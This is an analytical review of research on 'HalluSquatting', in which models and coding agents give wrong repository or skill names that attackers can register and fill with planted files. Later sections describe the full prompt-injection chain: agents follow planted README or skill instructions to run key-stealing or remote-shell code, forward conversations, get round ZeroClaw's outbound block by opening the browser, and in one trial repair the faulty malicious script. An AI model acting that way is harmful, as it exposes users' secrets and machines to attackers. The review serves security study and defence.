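| Model | Company | Wrong on recent projects | Wrong on old projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 100% | 3.9% |
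| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 99.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 72.3% | 0% |
| Average | | 92.4% | 0.9% |

The results were close to all-or-nothing, which the averages don't show. The ten recent projects and six models make 60 pairings, and in 53 of them the model was wrong all 100 times. For seven of the ten projects, none of the models' 4,200 answers gave the right address.

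The whole gap between the best and worst models therefore comes from the other three projects. Opus 4.5 got two of them right every time and the third 77 times out of 100. One of the two was UI-TARS-desktop, which TikTok's owner ByteDance hosts under its own account. GPT-5.2 got that one right 98 times out of 100. According to the team, models gave correct addresses only for projects older than their training cutoff. Opus 4.5 probably did best because it had learned more of the projects' addresses, not because it was more careful about the rest.

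In 3,000 answers about the old projects, only the two Gemini models made errors, about 28 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 19 of them on a single project, the programming book series *You Don't Know JS*.

The models rarely declined to give an address, and only 0.2% of the answers about recent projects contained no usable one. In another 9.7%, the model offered several addresses, up to six, and the team counted the first. That is reasonable for an agent that acts on its first answer, though a person might take a list of six as a sign of doubt. Some models also left a generic word such as "username" where the owner's name should be. A command containing that placeholder fails until someone replaces it, so it is closer to a visible gap in the answer than to an invented name.

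### A wrong name is not always one an attacker can take

A squatter can use a wrong address only if the owner's name in it is still free, and many of the names that models give are already taken. When asked for the address of one new project, for example, Opus 4.5 gave that of Oh My Zsh, a long-established tool for customising the command line, 98 times out of 100. For four other projects, its most frequent answer wrongly put the project under the account of its maker, Anthropic, and nobody else can register that account.

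Of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, about 5,540 were wrong, and 1,602 contained a name that an attacker could register. That is 27% of all the answers, or 29% of the wrong ones. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects.

An attacker also has to have registered the exact name the model produces. The models gave 1,616 distinct addresses, and only 18 of the registrable ones came from two or more models. Two of those 18 came from all six models and appeared 406 times in total, a quarter of all the registrable answers. For five of the ten projects, the top-ranked address across the models was available to register. Judging by the team's scores, these five addresses made up roughly 900 answers. Someone who had registered all five would have caught about 15% of the 6,000 requests, which is a lot of downloads for five free accounts but far less than 92.4%.

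The other five projects were much less promising targets. Each had a registrable name among its ten highest-ranked addresses, but the best one available ranked only seventh to tenth. An attacker who registered it would probably have received few requests.

The ranking is also wrong for three of those five projects, where the top address on the team's list of squatting candidates is the correct one. The highest-ranked address for UI-TARS-desktop is ByteDance's own, and its share exactly matches that of the correct answers from GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. The mistake doesn't affect the error rates, which don't depend on this list, but it weakens the team's argument that models concentrate on a few names an attacker can take.

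In 12 of the 60 pairings, the model gave the same address in at least 90% of its answers. The team infers that one registration would intercept most of the downloads in such cases, but this holds for only three of the 12. Of the other nine addresses, three were correct and six belonged to existing accounts.

All three were answers from OpenAI's models. Many of the registrable names follow one predictable pattern, which accounted for 46% to 47% of the addresses from the two GPT models, 15% to 38% of those from the Gemini models and 10% to 16% of those from the Claude models. A model's error rate is a poor guide to how useful it is to an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong every time, but no single address made up more than 35% of its answers for any of the ten projects. GPT-5.2 was wrong less often, but for five projects it gave the same registrable name in 59% to 100% of its answers, so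 a squatter would have done better by targeting its users.

### The same models inside coding assistants

People rarely clone software by querying a model on its own, so the team repeated the test in two products. One was Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, running Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team made 50 requests for each project, this time simply telling the assistant to clone it.

For recent projects, Gemini CLI gave a usable address in only 287 of 500 runs. Of those addresses, 235 (82%) were wrong, so 47% of all runs led to a wrong address. About 130 runs (26%) produced a registrable name, which is the rate that matters most for an attacker. A writer could correctly quote any of these three percentages as the product's failure rate.

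Gemini CLI found some correct addresses, which its underlying model alone never did, but its errors were worse in that they were more predictable. The pattern that produces many registrable names was its most common answer for eight of the ten projects, compared with three when the team queried the model directly. The danger again depended heavily on the project. For two projects, 72% of runs produced a registrable name, and for three others none did.

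The second product was Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor, which lets the user choose among models from several companies. The team gave six models 20 plain requests for each project. Two newer Gemini models, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, replaced the Gemini models used in the direct test. Only these two and the two GPT models usually searched first, which kept their error rates to 8% or less, even though GPT-5.1 had been wrong 99.9% of the time from memory.

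The two Claude models were at opposite extremes. Opus 4.5 made no errors in the 155 runs that produced a usable address. Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in 71.5% of runs, mainly because it searched in fewer than a third of them. Both models come from the same company and generation, and they had the same tools and received the same requests.

Even the perfect score should be treated with some caution, because zero errors in 155 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%, and the runs covered only ten projects. Opus 4.5 can evidently make the same mistake in the same product. In 100 separate runs in Cursor CLI on a different project, it gave the correct address 32% of the time and one particular name that was available to register 11% of the time.

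The researchers conclude that the application is the critical variable. Their comparison of Gemini CLI with Cursor CLI doesn't quite establish this, because the first ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second ran Gemini 3 Flash. The January and April versions of Cursor CLI provide better evidence, because both ran Gemini 3 Flash and errors on plain requests fell sharply between them. The January version searched in only 5% to 15% of runs, and every usable address it gave was the same registrable name, whereas the April version searched in 95% of runs when given a plain request. Cursor's changes therefore made a large difference. But the contrast between Opus and Sonnet shows that the choice of model can matter just as much, at least in a product that lets the model decide whether to search.

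In tests of the full attack, the six coding assistants fetched the planted copy in 20% to 65% of trials. Tom's Hardware reports rates of 20% to 35% for Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot, and describes the results for applications as better than those for bare models but "still pretty bad". That description is fair, but the rates are rough because each assistant had only 20 trials. Four successful attacks in 20 trials could come from a true rate between about 6% and 44%, and 13 from a true rate between about 41% and 85%. The test shows that all six assistants could make the mistake, but it can barely distinguish the most vulnerable from the least.

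The project in that test was also unusually favourable to an attacker. When the team queried the six models directly, one registrable name made up an average of 57% of the answers, compared with at most 35% for any of the ten projects in the main test. This was a reasonable choice for a test meant to show that the attack could work, but a typical trending project would probably give an attacker fewer downloads than the 20% to 65% suggests.

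### How the user words the request

The wording of a request can affect whether the user gets the right address. The team tried nine wordings in Cursor CLI with three models, making 20 requests for each combination. The table shows the share of wrong addresses for six of those wordings, all for the project the team used in the full attack.

| What the user does | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Sonnet 4.5 |
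|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the assistant to clone the project | 6% | 6% | 100% |
| Says they need to clone it | 26% | 0% | 65% |
| Asks what the clone command is | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Asks for the address to clone from | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks the assistant to write a command | 60% | 53% | 15% |
| Asks the assistant to print a command | 90% | 100% | 20% |

Sonnet 4.5 was always wrong when told to clone the project and mostly right when asked to print the command, whereas the other two models did well on the first request and badly on the second. A plausible explanation is that each model has learned to research some requests and simply carry out others, but the models differ in which requests they research. The team didn't test why the models behaved differently.

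Questions were the safest wording in this table, but they did not prevent errors on every project. The team tried four of the wordings on four more projects. On one of those projects, all three models were wrong about half the time, even when the user asked a question. Other projects had the same name, and searching did not show which one the user meant. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate on plain requests averaged 12% across the five projects, and most of those errors came from this one.

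Gemini and GPT did worst when asked only to print a command. For the attack to work, the user then has to run that command, and can read the address first, though they may well not notice that it is wrong. A plain instruction to clone a project leaves everything to the agent, so it is closer to the situation that HalluSquatting depends on. For that request, two of the three models were usually right. An attacker also can't choose the wording. How often real users hit a bad combination of model and phrasing depends on how they word their requests, which the study did not measure.

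Another batch of tests makes the exact percentages in the table look less stable. Each model had 100 runs on the same project, also in Cursor CLI, and the paper describes the request as one to print the command. Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct address in 85% of these runs, although it had been wrong in 90% of the smaller test. If the request was actually a plain instruction to clone, that would explain Gemini's result but not GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong name in 84% of runs, compared with a 6% error rate for plain requests in the smaller test. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The broad finding that wording matters is probably safe, because the differences are large and recur across projects, but a figure from 20 runs may not hold up if someone repeats the test.

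### Where "up to 85%" comes from

The most widely quoted figure in the coverage is an error rate of up to 85% when models are asked for a repository, which comes from the paper's abstract. SecurityWeek took it as the highest rate at which models invented an address, while The Hacker News took it as the highest rate at which they gave the same wrong name.

The 85% figure can't be a maximum, because the average error rate for recent projects in the direct test was 92.4% and the highest was 100%. Tom's Hardware and Xakep both report 85% as a maximum and 92.4% as an average, apparently without noticing the contradiction.

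The second reading is closer but doesn't fit either. In one test of Gemini CLI, the highest share for a single registrable name was 84% of the usable answers about one project. The abstract may refer to this result, or to one from an earlier draft. But 84% isn't the maximum across all tests, because in the direct test GPT-5.2 gave the same registrable name for one project in all 100 answers. GPT-5.2's error rate of 85.7% is also near the quoted figure, but it is an average, not a maximum.

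The figure in the abstract is lower than several in the body, so the mismatch doesn't suggest that the team inflated its results. The 85% is not the chance of a successful attack, though, because a wrong address is only the first thing an attack needs.

### Projects and models the tests left out

The direct test involved thousands of answers but only ten recent projects. Asking the same model about the same project another 100 times shows how consistent the model is, but reveals little about other projects. The registrable share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across the ten, so a different ten could easily have produced an average well above or below 27%. One project also changed its name during the study, after the team had recorded the correct addresses, so the researchers had to adjust their scoring.

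The contrast between old and recent projects may be less sharp in general than it is in this test. All five old projects are extremely well-known lists, books or study guides for programmers, and many thousands of web pages link to them, so they differ from the recent projects in fame as well as age. The test therefore can't show how models do on an obscure project from 2018 or a moderately popular one from 2023, and much of the software people install is probably like these. If the team is right that models know what appears in their training data, results for such projects should fall between those for the two groups tested.

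Every request also left out the owner's name, which is realistic for someone who has heard about a project from a colleague or a video. Someone who finds it on GitHub can paste the full address, so the model doesn't have to guess the owner. The study's error rates apply only to requests that leave the owner out, and the team has no data on what share of downloads begin that way.

The direct test covered six models from three companies, none of them open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Counting the product tests, the team tried about ten models on repositories, including a version of xAI's Grok. In the 100 runs in Cursor CLI, Grok gave the correct address 38% of the time and the most common wrong name 28% of the time. Because the results were consistent across companies, other models of the same period probably had the same weakness when they answered from memory. But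 the results don't justify the headline's claim about "every available model", which includes models nobody had tested and doesn't distinguish between a model on its own and one that can look things up.

Newer models have since replaced all six, and nobody appears to have published a retest of repository names on the current ones. Repeating the test with the same ten projects would show little, because those projects are probably in the training data of models with later cutoffs. These models would get more of the names right without being any better at handling unfamiliar projects. A fair retest would need projects from after the new cutoffs. It would also have to count how often a model declines to guess or asks who the owner is, since doing so more often would be an improvement even if the model gave no more correct addresses.

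The closest evidence on newer models is about software packages, which developers install by a single name that doesn't include an owner. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names mentioned by five leading models of 2026 did not exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. Those rates are far lower than the rates for repositories, presumably because most of the packages a model mentions are well established, whereas the HalluSquatting team deliberately asked about new projects. But the best models were still inventing package names after two years of progress, so there is little reason to assume that the repository problem has gone away.

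## Does it extend to agent skills?

The assistants in the HalluSquatting tests did badly at installing skills, even though a request to install a skill often contains its full title, which ought to make the task easier than finding a repository whose owner the user hasn't named. In 127 of 140 attempts to install 14 skills (90.7%), OpenClaw chose a name that an attacker could register. Four different models failed every time they tried to install one very popular skill.

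The causes differ from those for repositories, where the model lacks a fact that it might have learned from later training data. With skills, the problem comes mainly from how ClawHub names them and how its installation guide is worded. The team deliberately tested skills whose names cause the problem, so the results are less general than the percentages suggest.

### How an assistant loses the name

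OpenClaw's documentation page *ClawHub* shows that publishers on the marketplace set a skill's display name and its install identifier separately. To turn a user's request into an install command, the assistant first reads ClawHub's installation guide. Sometimes it then writes an identifier without searching, and sometimes it searches ClawHub and installs the top result. It could also show the user the results and ask which one to install, but the team never saw an assistant do this.

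The assistant sometimes drops a word from the skill's title, often a generic one, and tries to install a skill under the shortened name. For most of the skills where this happened, the correct identifier was the full title with hyphens between the words. The user had already given the model all the information it needed, so a later training cutoff wouldn't obviously help.

In other cases the title and the identifier have little in common. Suppose a publisher calls a skill "Weekly Budget Helper" and gives it the identifier wbh2. An assistant can't work out the identifier from the title, and if it doesn't look the skill up, it will make one up from the title's words. Copying the title from ClawHub's page doesn't prevent this, because the title itself misleads the assistant.

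Searching doesn't always turn up the genuine skill either. When the team searched in English for three skills with Chinese documentation, none of them appeared in the first ten results. The paper gives English titles for all three but also says their titles are not in English, so the team may have searched for translations. If so, the problem affects people who hear about a Chinese skill and ask for it in English, but not people who copy its title from the page.

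### One popular skill, four models

The team first tested ClawHub's second most downloaded skill, which had 212,000 installs. They asked OpenClaw to install it ten times with each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6). None of the 40 attempts installed the right skill. In 38 of them, the assistant used the same shortened name, which was available to register. In the other two, Opus chose a different skill that already existed.

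The researchers ran every attempt by hand, which limited them to ten per combination. Each attempt used a fresh copy of the assistant with default settings and no memory of earlier conversations. Even ten failures out of ten could come from a true failure rate as low as about 69%. The combined result is much more certain, although three of the four models come from the same company.

This skill would also have been a better target for an attacker than any of the ten recent repositories. For those, the top-ranked name accounted for at most 35% of the wrong addresses, whereas here one name accounted for 95% of all attempts. This is probably because the model took the skill's name from the user's own words, and dropping a word from a short title leaves very few possible names, while an invented repository owner could be called almost anything.

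### Fourteen skills and three assistants

The team then tested 14 skills in OpenClaw using only one model, Sonnet 4.6. Seven skills had titles that the assistant was likely to shorten by a word, and seven had titles that didn't match their identifiers. The assistant chose a registrable name in 60 of 70 attempts with the first group and 67 of 70 with the second. In the other 13 attempts, it installed the right skill.

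The assistant got ten of the 14 skills wrong in every attempt and two more wrong in nine of ten attempts. For one of the remaining two, it kept the whole title in eight of ten attempts, so a title of the risky kind doesn't always cause an error. For the other, it searched in some attempts and found the correct identifier three times.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested three of these skills in OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, again with Sonnet 4.6. The assistants chose a registrable name in 85 of 90 attempts (94.4%): 27 of 30 for OpenClaw, 28 of 30 for ZeroClaw and all 30 for NanoClaw. The OpenClaw figures match those for the same three skills in the previous experiment, so the team may have counted those 30 attempts twice. Without the OpenClaw attempts, the result is 58 of 60.

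The paper concludes that the weakness is universal among assistants that use ClawHub. The three programs tested differ in their code: ZeroClaw is a rewrite in another programming language, and NanoClaw has only about 700 lines. But they shared a model, a marketplace and an installation guide in this test, so similar results are unsurprising. The results also don't show how an assistant with a different marketplace would behave.

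The counts may also include some names that the assistants found instead of inventing. The team classed a name as registrable if nobody held it on ClawHub at the time of the attempt. But according to the paper's ethics section, the team registered the names itself for these experiments and filled them with copies of the genuine skills. If the copies were already online, an assistant that searched could have found one. The copies were visible at some point, because they came top in the team's searches for the three Chinese skills.

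An attacker would create the same situation by registering a name, so the figures may still be a fair guide to how often an assistant would fetch a planted skill, though it is less certain that they show how often it would invent the name if nobody had planted anything.

The 100% in the paper's abstract comes from the worst combinations, most of which had only ten attempts. The tests in the assistants used only one phrasing, the word "install" followed by the title. They therefore can't support The Hacker News's statement that assistants used the same wrong name across different phrasings in up to 100% of skill installs.

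### The installation guide

In the fourth experiment, the team tried to find out why the word was dropped. They suspected ClawHub's installation guide, which repeats one generic word throughout its headings, explanations and example commands. A model that has just read the guide might treat the word as boilerplate and leave it out of the skill's name.

To test this, the researchers queried six chat models directly, without OpenClaw or any ClawHub software. They attached the guide and asked what command an assistant should run when a user requests the popular skill from the first experiment. They then repeated the test with placeholders in the guide replacing the generic word and one other common word. They ran each version ten times on each model.

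| Model | Dropped the word, original guide | Dropped the word, altered guide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Instant | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Fast | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 48 of 60 | 17 of 60 |

Changing a few words in the guide cut the error rate from 80% to 28%, so the guide contributes to the error. It can't be the only cause, because Opus 4.6 dropped the word every time with either version. The team attributes this to the model's training or internal reasoning.

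The user's wording also mattered. When the researchers simply asked for a shell command to install the skill and attached the original guide, both Gemini models dropped the word in all five attempts, but the Claude and ChatGPT models never did. Without a guide, none of the six models dropped it, but most made other mistakes, such as suggesting unrelated software packages or web addresses. Only Gemini 3 Thinking found the real skill every time, by searching the web.

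The team didn't try the wording behind the 80% figure without the guide, so it's unclear how often the models would have dropped the word anyway. The placeholders were also unnatural and may have affected how the models read the rest of the guide. A version in ordinary English would have been a better test, and ClawHub could actually have used it.

The paper attributes the dropped words in the earlier experiments to the guide, but its evidence covers only one skill. Three other skills with the same generic word in their titles failed at a similar rate, in 29 of 30 attempts, so the explanation probably holds for them too. For the remaining three, the assistant dropped different words, and the team didn't test why.

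### How common such names are

The team picked the 14 skills because their titles contained a word that assistants tend to drop or didn't match their identifiers. The 90.7% therefore estimates how often Sonnet 4.6 fails on names that looked error-prone, not on a sample of the skills people install. The rate could be close to zero for a skill with a plain title and a matching identifier, but the paper doesn't report a test on such skills.

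The marketplace is also very large. *After the Party* (2026), a Monash University study of ClawHub, examined security scans of 61,990 skills, so the HalluSquatting team tested about one in 4,400. The small sample matters less because demand is concentrated. According to *After the Party*, the top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, and an attacker would care mainly about those. The skill with 212,000 installs is a serious case even if few others share its problem.

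The team first tried the ten most-installed skills, which would have been a more useful sample, but didn't report how many of the ten went wrong. ClawHub could help fill this gap by checking how many of its most popular skills have titles that don't match their identifiers. That would show how many downloads are at risk from mismatched titles, but not how many assistants would search before installing.

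The install command also seems to have changed. In OpenClaw's earlier documentation, users installed a skill by its identifier alone, as the assistants in the tests tried to do. The examples on the newer page put the publisher's name first, which OpenClaw gives as the format for skills that ClawHub has scanned or a publisher has claimed. OpenClaw doesn't link the change to the HalluSquatting report.

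If assistants now have to include the publisher, a shortened identifier is no longer enough to reach an attacker's skill. But users seldom know who published a skill, so the assistant must look that up or guess. If it guesses, it is in the same position as a coding assistant that has to supply a repository's owner. The team's results can't show how often assistants would guess.

### Recommending skills that nobody has published

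*Skills That Don't Exist*, a separate study from July 2026, examined what happens when people describe a task and ask an agent to recommend a skill for it. The researchers sent 15,000 requests to 12 systems. Some requests were based on descriptions of real skills and others on questions from developer forums. Four of the systems were models queried directly, and the other eight each combined a model with an agent. The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw and the open-source coding assistant OpenCode.

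The researchers counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in any live skill registry or on GitHub. All 12 systems invented some names. On average, 36.0% of the names from the models and 36.9% of those from the agents were invented, with a range from 6.5% to 62.0%. The average rose to 43.1% for the forum questions, which are closer to what a real user would ask.

These are shares of the different names each system produced. A user's chance of getting an invented name on any one request is probably lower, because the systems on average recommended nothing for about two-thirds of requests. Claude Code recommended nothing for 91% of requests and produced only 234 different names, of which 81 were invented. OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4-mini, produced many more names, of which 25.5% were invented.

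The study's totals are also hard to reconcile. The counts for the 12 systems add up to 18,338 invented names, about three times the 6,212 that the researchers use to compare the systems. The researchers evidently used different counting rules for the two totals. If the larger one includes names that they had not fully confirmed as invented, the average rates are too high.

Web search helped less with skills than with repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could search and was instructed to verify each name, yet it invented 49.4% of them. According to the researchers, a made-up name usually describes a real task, so a search for it returns many relevant pages, which the model takes as confirmation. A search for an actual project is more likely to lead to a page with its address.

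Search may still have made some difference. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 6.5%, when the researchers queried it directly with its built-in search. They attribute this mainly to caution, because the model recommended nothing for 52.5% of requests. But in OpenClaw, with a different search tool, the same model recommended nothing slightly more often and still had a rate almost four times as high. The search tool or the agent's instructions seem likelier than caution to explain the difference.

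The models also couldn't reliably recognise their own inventions. When the researchers asked seven of them whether particular skills existed, the models rejected most names, real or not, and did about as well as chance. In another test, the researchers gave four smaller models a short list of real skills with each request. The models' average rate of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%, but none recommended the right skill more than 16% of the time.

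### How often the invented names recur

The researchers tested whether an attacker could predict these names by giving 500 of the requests to seven systems ten times each. When Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, it gave its most frequent one in 7.8 of the ten runs on average, and in 53% of cases it gave the same name every time. The open-weight models repeated a name only 1.5 to 2 times in ten.

Different systems agreed much less often. The full study found 5,669 distinct invented names, and 92.8% of them came from only one of the 12 systems. The researchers report that the shared names account for 15.3% of all occurrences, about twice their share of the distinct names. However, their figures are consistent with counting each name once for every system that produced it. Every shared name would then count at least twice, so the 15.3% would not measure how often users would see these names.

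The researchers also calculate that the 500 most frequent invented names account for 57% of the invented recommendations in the repeated test. That figure comes from the same 500 requests that produced the names. Real users would ask other questions and get other names, so an attacker would probably catch a smaller share.

To show that an agent could install a skill whose name it had invented, the researchers chose a name that Claude Code repeatedly gave in response to one request. They published a harmless skill under that name on GitHub and repeated the request in an isolated environment. Claude Code recommended the skill again and, when told to go ahead, searched GitHub, found their skill and installed it. This single demonstration used a request they already knew would produce the name, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

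### Whether the studies support each other

In the HalluSquatting tests, the user asks for a real skill and the assistant gets its name wrong. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, the user asks for help with a task, and the name the agent gives may not correspond to any real skill. An attacker who exploits a misnamed skill benefits from the original's popularity, and can reach most of the people who ask for that skill by registering one name. Invented recommendations are spread over thousands of names, and each may come up only in answer to a particular question.

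Recommendations also give the user a chance to reject a skill, since the agent proposes it before installing it. But a user who asked for a suggestion has no original to compare it with, unlike one who asked for a particular skill. The study didn't test whether people would install what the agents suggested.

Both studies found, in OpenClaw and with Sonnet 4.6, that agents produce plausible skill names without reliably checking them against a registry. The larger study found this across far more requests than the HalluSquatting team could run by hand. However, it provides no support for the 90.7% figure, because it didn't include requests to install skills by title. Its results suggest that the near-total agreement between models in the HalluSquatting test depends on the user naming a particular skill, since models given only a task mostly invented different names.

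## Does a wrong download lead to running code?

A planted repository or skill does damage only if an agent acts on its contents. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried the full attack on six coding assistants and three personal assistants, and all nine ran the team's code in at least some trials. The attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials on the coding assistants and 40% to 100% on the personal assistants.

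These rates count cases in which the agent fetched the attacker's files and then carried out the instructions in them. In the tests on coding assistants, the agent followed the instructions after about three in five downloads.

### From download to execution

The team tested each coding assistant 20 times per setup, always with the same popular project. Gemini CLI, for example, fetched the planted copy in 10 of 20 trials and ran the planted script in 4 of those 10, so the attack succeeded in 20% of trials.

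| Coding assistant | Model | What the files told the agent to do | Fetched | Carried out, of those fetched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Run a script | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | Misuse its own tools | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 | 20% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | Run a script | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Run a script | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
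| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Misuse its own tools | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 35% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | Run a script | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | Run a script | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Run a script | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |

The paper reports Cline's second figure as 9 of 20, counting all its trials. Cline fetched the copy in only 11 of them, so it ran the script after 9 of 11 downloads.

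The paper's text also gives 20% to 65% as the rate at which the assistants fetched the copy, but its table shows that this is the overall rate of successful attacks and that fetch rates ranged from 35% to 100%. Botnet size estimates based on the 20% to 65% range, such as the comparison with Mirai, therefore count successful attacks rather than downloads.

Across all eight setups, the assistants fetched the copy in 89 of 160 trials and followed the planted instructions in 55 of those 89 (62%). That share ranged from about a third for Cursor CLI to all seven downloads for Copilot Chat, but most of the differences between products are uncertain because the samples are small. Seven out of seven is consistent with a true rate as low as 59%, and four out of ten with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

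The fetch rates may be no more stable. Cursor CLI with a Grok model fetched the planted copy in 17 of 20 trials, but a Grok model in the same product gave that copy's address in only 28 of 100 separate runs. The team may have used different versions or wordings, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

It also doesn't explain the 34 downloads after which nothing happened. According to the paper, no coding assistant refused to run anything because of what the files contained. The agents may have overlooked the instructions, or read them and moved on to something else. If so, the attacks failed by luck, and the same agent could well follow the instructions next time.

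For the personal assistants, the team ran ten trials of each step and tested both kinds of instruction on every combination of assistant and model.

| Personal assistant | Model | Fetched | Misused its own tools | Ran the hidden code | Overall for the hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
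| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The team itself installed the harmful skill on its own machine to test the second step, so Opus 4.6 has ten trials of that step despite only eight successful downloads. The team then multiplied the rates for the two steps to get the overall figure. The download counts match those in the naming tests of one popular skill, so the team may have reused those results.

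Once the assistants had the skill, they ran the hidden code in 88% of trials on average. Three of the five combinations used Sonnet 4.6, so the average largely reflects that model's behavior.

### Running a script or misusing the agent's tools

In the script tests, the agent ran a program supplied by the attacker. On the coding assistants, this program searched the machine for files containing access keys and sent them to the team's server. On the personal assistants, it gave the team's server control of the command line. Both are remote code execution, but the second is closer to what a botnet needs, because an attacker who controls the command line can keep sending new commands.

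In the other tests, the agent did the harm with abilities it already had, without a program supplied by the attacker. Coding assistants sent a summary of the user's conversation to the team's server, or told the user to visit a web address the team had chosen. Personal assistants forwarded every message between the user and the agent. An attacker could steal secrets this way without adding the machine to a botnet.

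Misuse of the agent's tools can be hard to block. ZeroClaw blocks its agent from sending data out with the usual command, so the agent sent the conversation and its stored memories by opening the user's browser at the team's address.

The OpenClaw tests allow a fair comparison of how often each kind of instruction works, because the model and the product version stayed the same. With GPT-5.4 Codex, the paper's label for GPT-5.4 used through OpenAI's Codex service, OpenClaw misused its tools in all ten trials and ran the hidden code in four. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The tests on coding assistants don't allow this comparison, because the team used different models for the two tests on Cursor and different product versions for the two on Gemini CLI.

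### What changed the outcome

An agent has to read the instructions in a downloaded project before it can follow them. Gemini CLI and Cline often opened the project's README, the file that explains how to install and use it, right after cloning the repository, so one request from the user was enough for the whole attack. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat usually needed a follow-up, such as a question about how to run the project. The same assistant could need one request in some runs and two in others.

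Requiring a follow-up from the user did little to stop the script from running in these tests. Copilot Chat needed one and ran the script after every download, while Gemini CLI often didn't need one and ran it after four downloads in ten. Most people who clone a project presumably want to use it and will sooner or later ask how. Someone who only wants to read the code may never ask, and would probably be safer. With skills, the planted code similarly ran when the user later asked the assistant to use the skill.

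Whether a wrong download leads to running code may depend heavily on what the user asks for next. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, altered files in 20 real projects so that ordinary work on them could leak a planted secret. In each of 1,920 runs, they gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, one of four jobs. The secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the job was to run the project's tests, 24.9% when it was to set the project up, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Running tests gives an agent a reason to execute the altered files, but it may be able to fix a bug without touching them.

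Of the four jobs, setting up a project is the closest to what a HalluSquatting victim would ask for. The 24.9% is well below the 62% in the HalluSquatting tests, but the two figures measure different attacks. Zhu and colleagues hid the harmful code among the project's own files, while the HalluSquatting team also gave the agent instructions to run it.

#### Approval before a command runs

Cline's default settings let Python commands run without approval, but the paper doesn't list the approval settings for the other assistants in these trials. If some of them asked for approval, a researcher must have given it. Those results would show what happens after a user approves a command, but not how often real users would approve it.

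There is some evidence that people wouldn't notice anything wrong. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in README files to make agents leak private data. The attack worked in up to 85% of attempts on a commercial agent, and none of the 15 people in a user study spotted the planted text. With so few participants, the true share who would spot it could still be as high as about 22%. People may also notice an odd command more easily in an approval request, which shows a single command instead of a whole document, unless the command looks like part of the setup.

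#### Inspecting the code first

In the OpenClaw tests, only GPT-5.4 Codex fully inspected the skill's scripts first, and it sometimes refused to run them. The Claude models ran the hidden code every time. Inspection did not protect against the plainer attack, in which GPT-5.4 Codex forwarded the user's messages in all ten trials.

The order was reversed in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, so GPT-5.4 can't be called the more careful model in general. GPT-5.4 in Codex leaked the secret in 22.6% of runs without extra skills or rules, compared with 6.6% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. When GPT-5.4 ran in a different agent, OpenCode, its rate was only 7.7%, so the agent around the model matters too.

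Some of the low rates may reflect inactivity more than caution. Zhu and colleagues recorded no completed tasks in 610 runs of Claude Code. Either their scoring failed or the agent did very little and so had fewer chances to run a planted file.

Inspection also has to come before execution. When Zhu and colleagues gave Codex a set of ordinary skills, it warned the user in 10.1% of runs. Adding security rules raised this to 14.8%, but the warnings often came too late to stop the harmful code. The secret still leaked in 22.3% of runs with the rules, compared with 25.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

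An agent trying to be helpful may also make a faulty attack work. In one HalluSquatting trial, the planted script contained an error, and the agent corrected the script and reran it until the theft succeeded. The team didn't measure how often this happens.

### Would newer models do better?

Some successors to the models in these tests resist planted instructions much better. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) took 43 attacks that people had hidden in text on GitHub and replayed them offline to five recent models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never complied, and neither did the larger of two GPT-5.6 models. The smaller one, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight of the 43 (19%).

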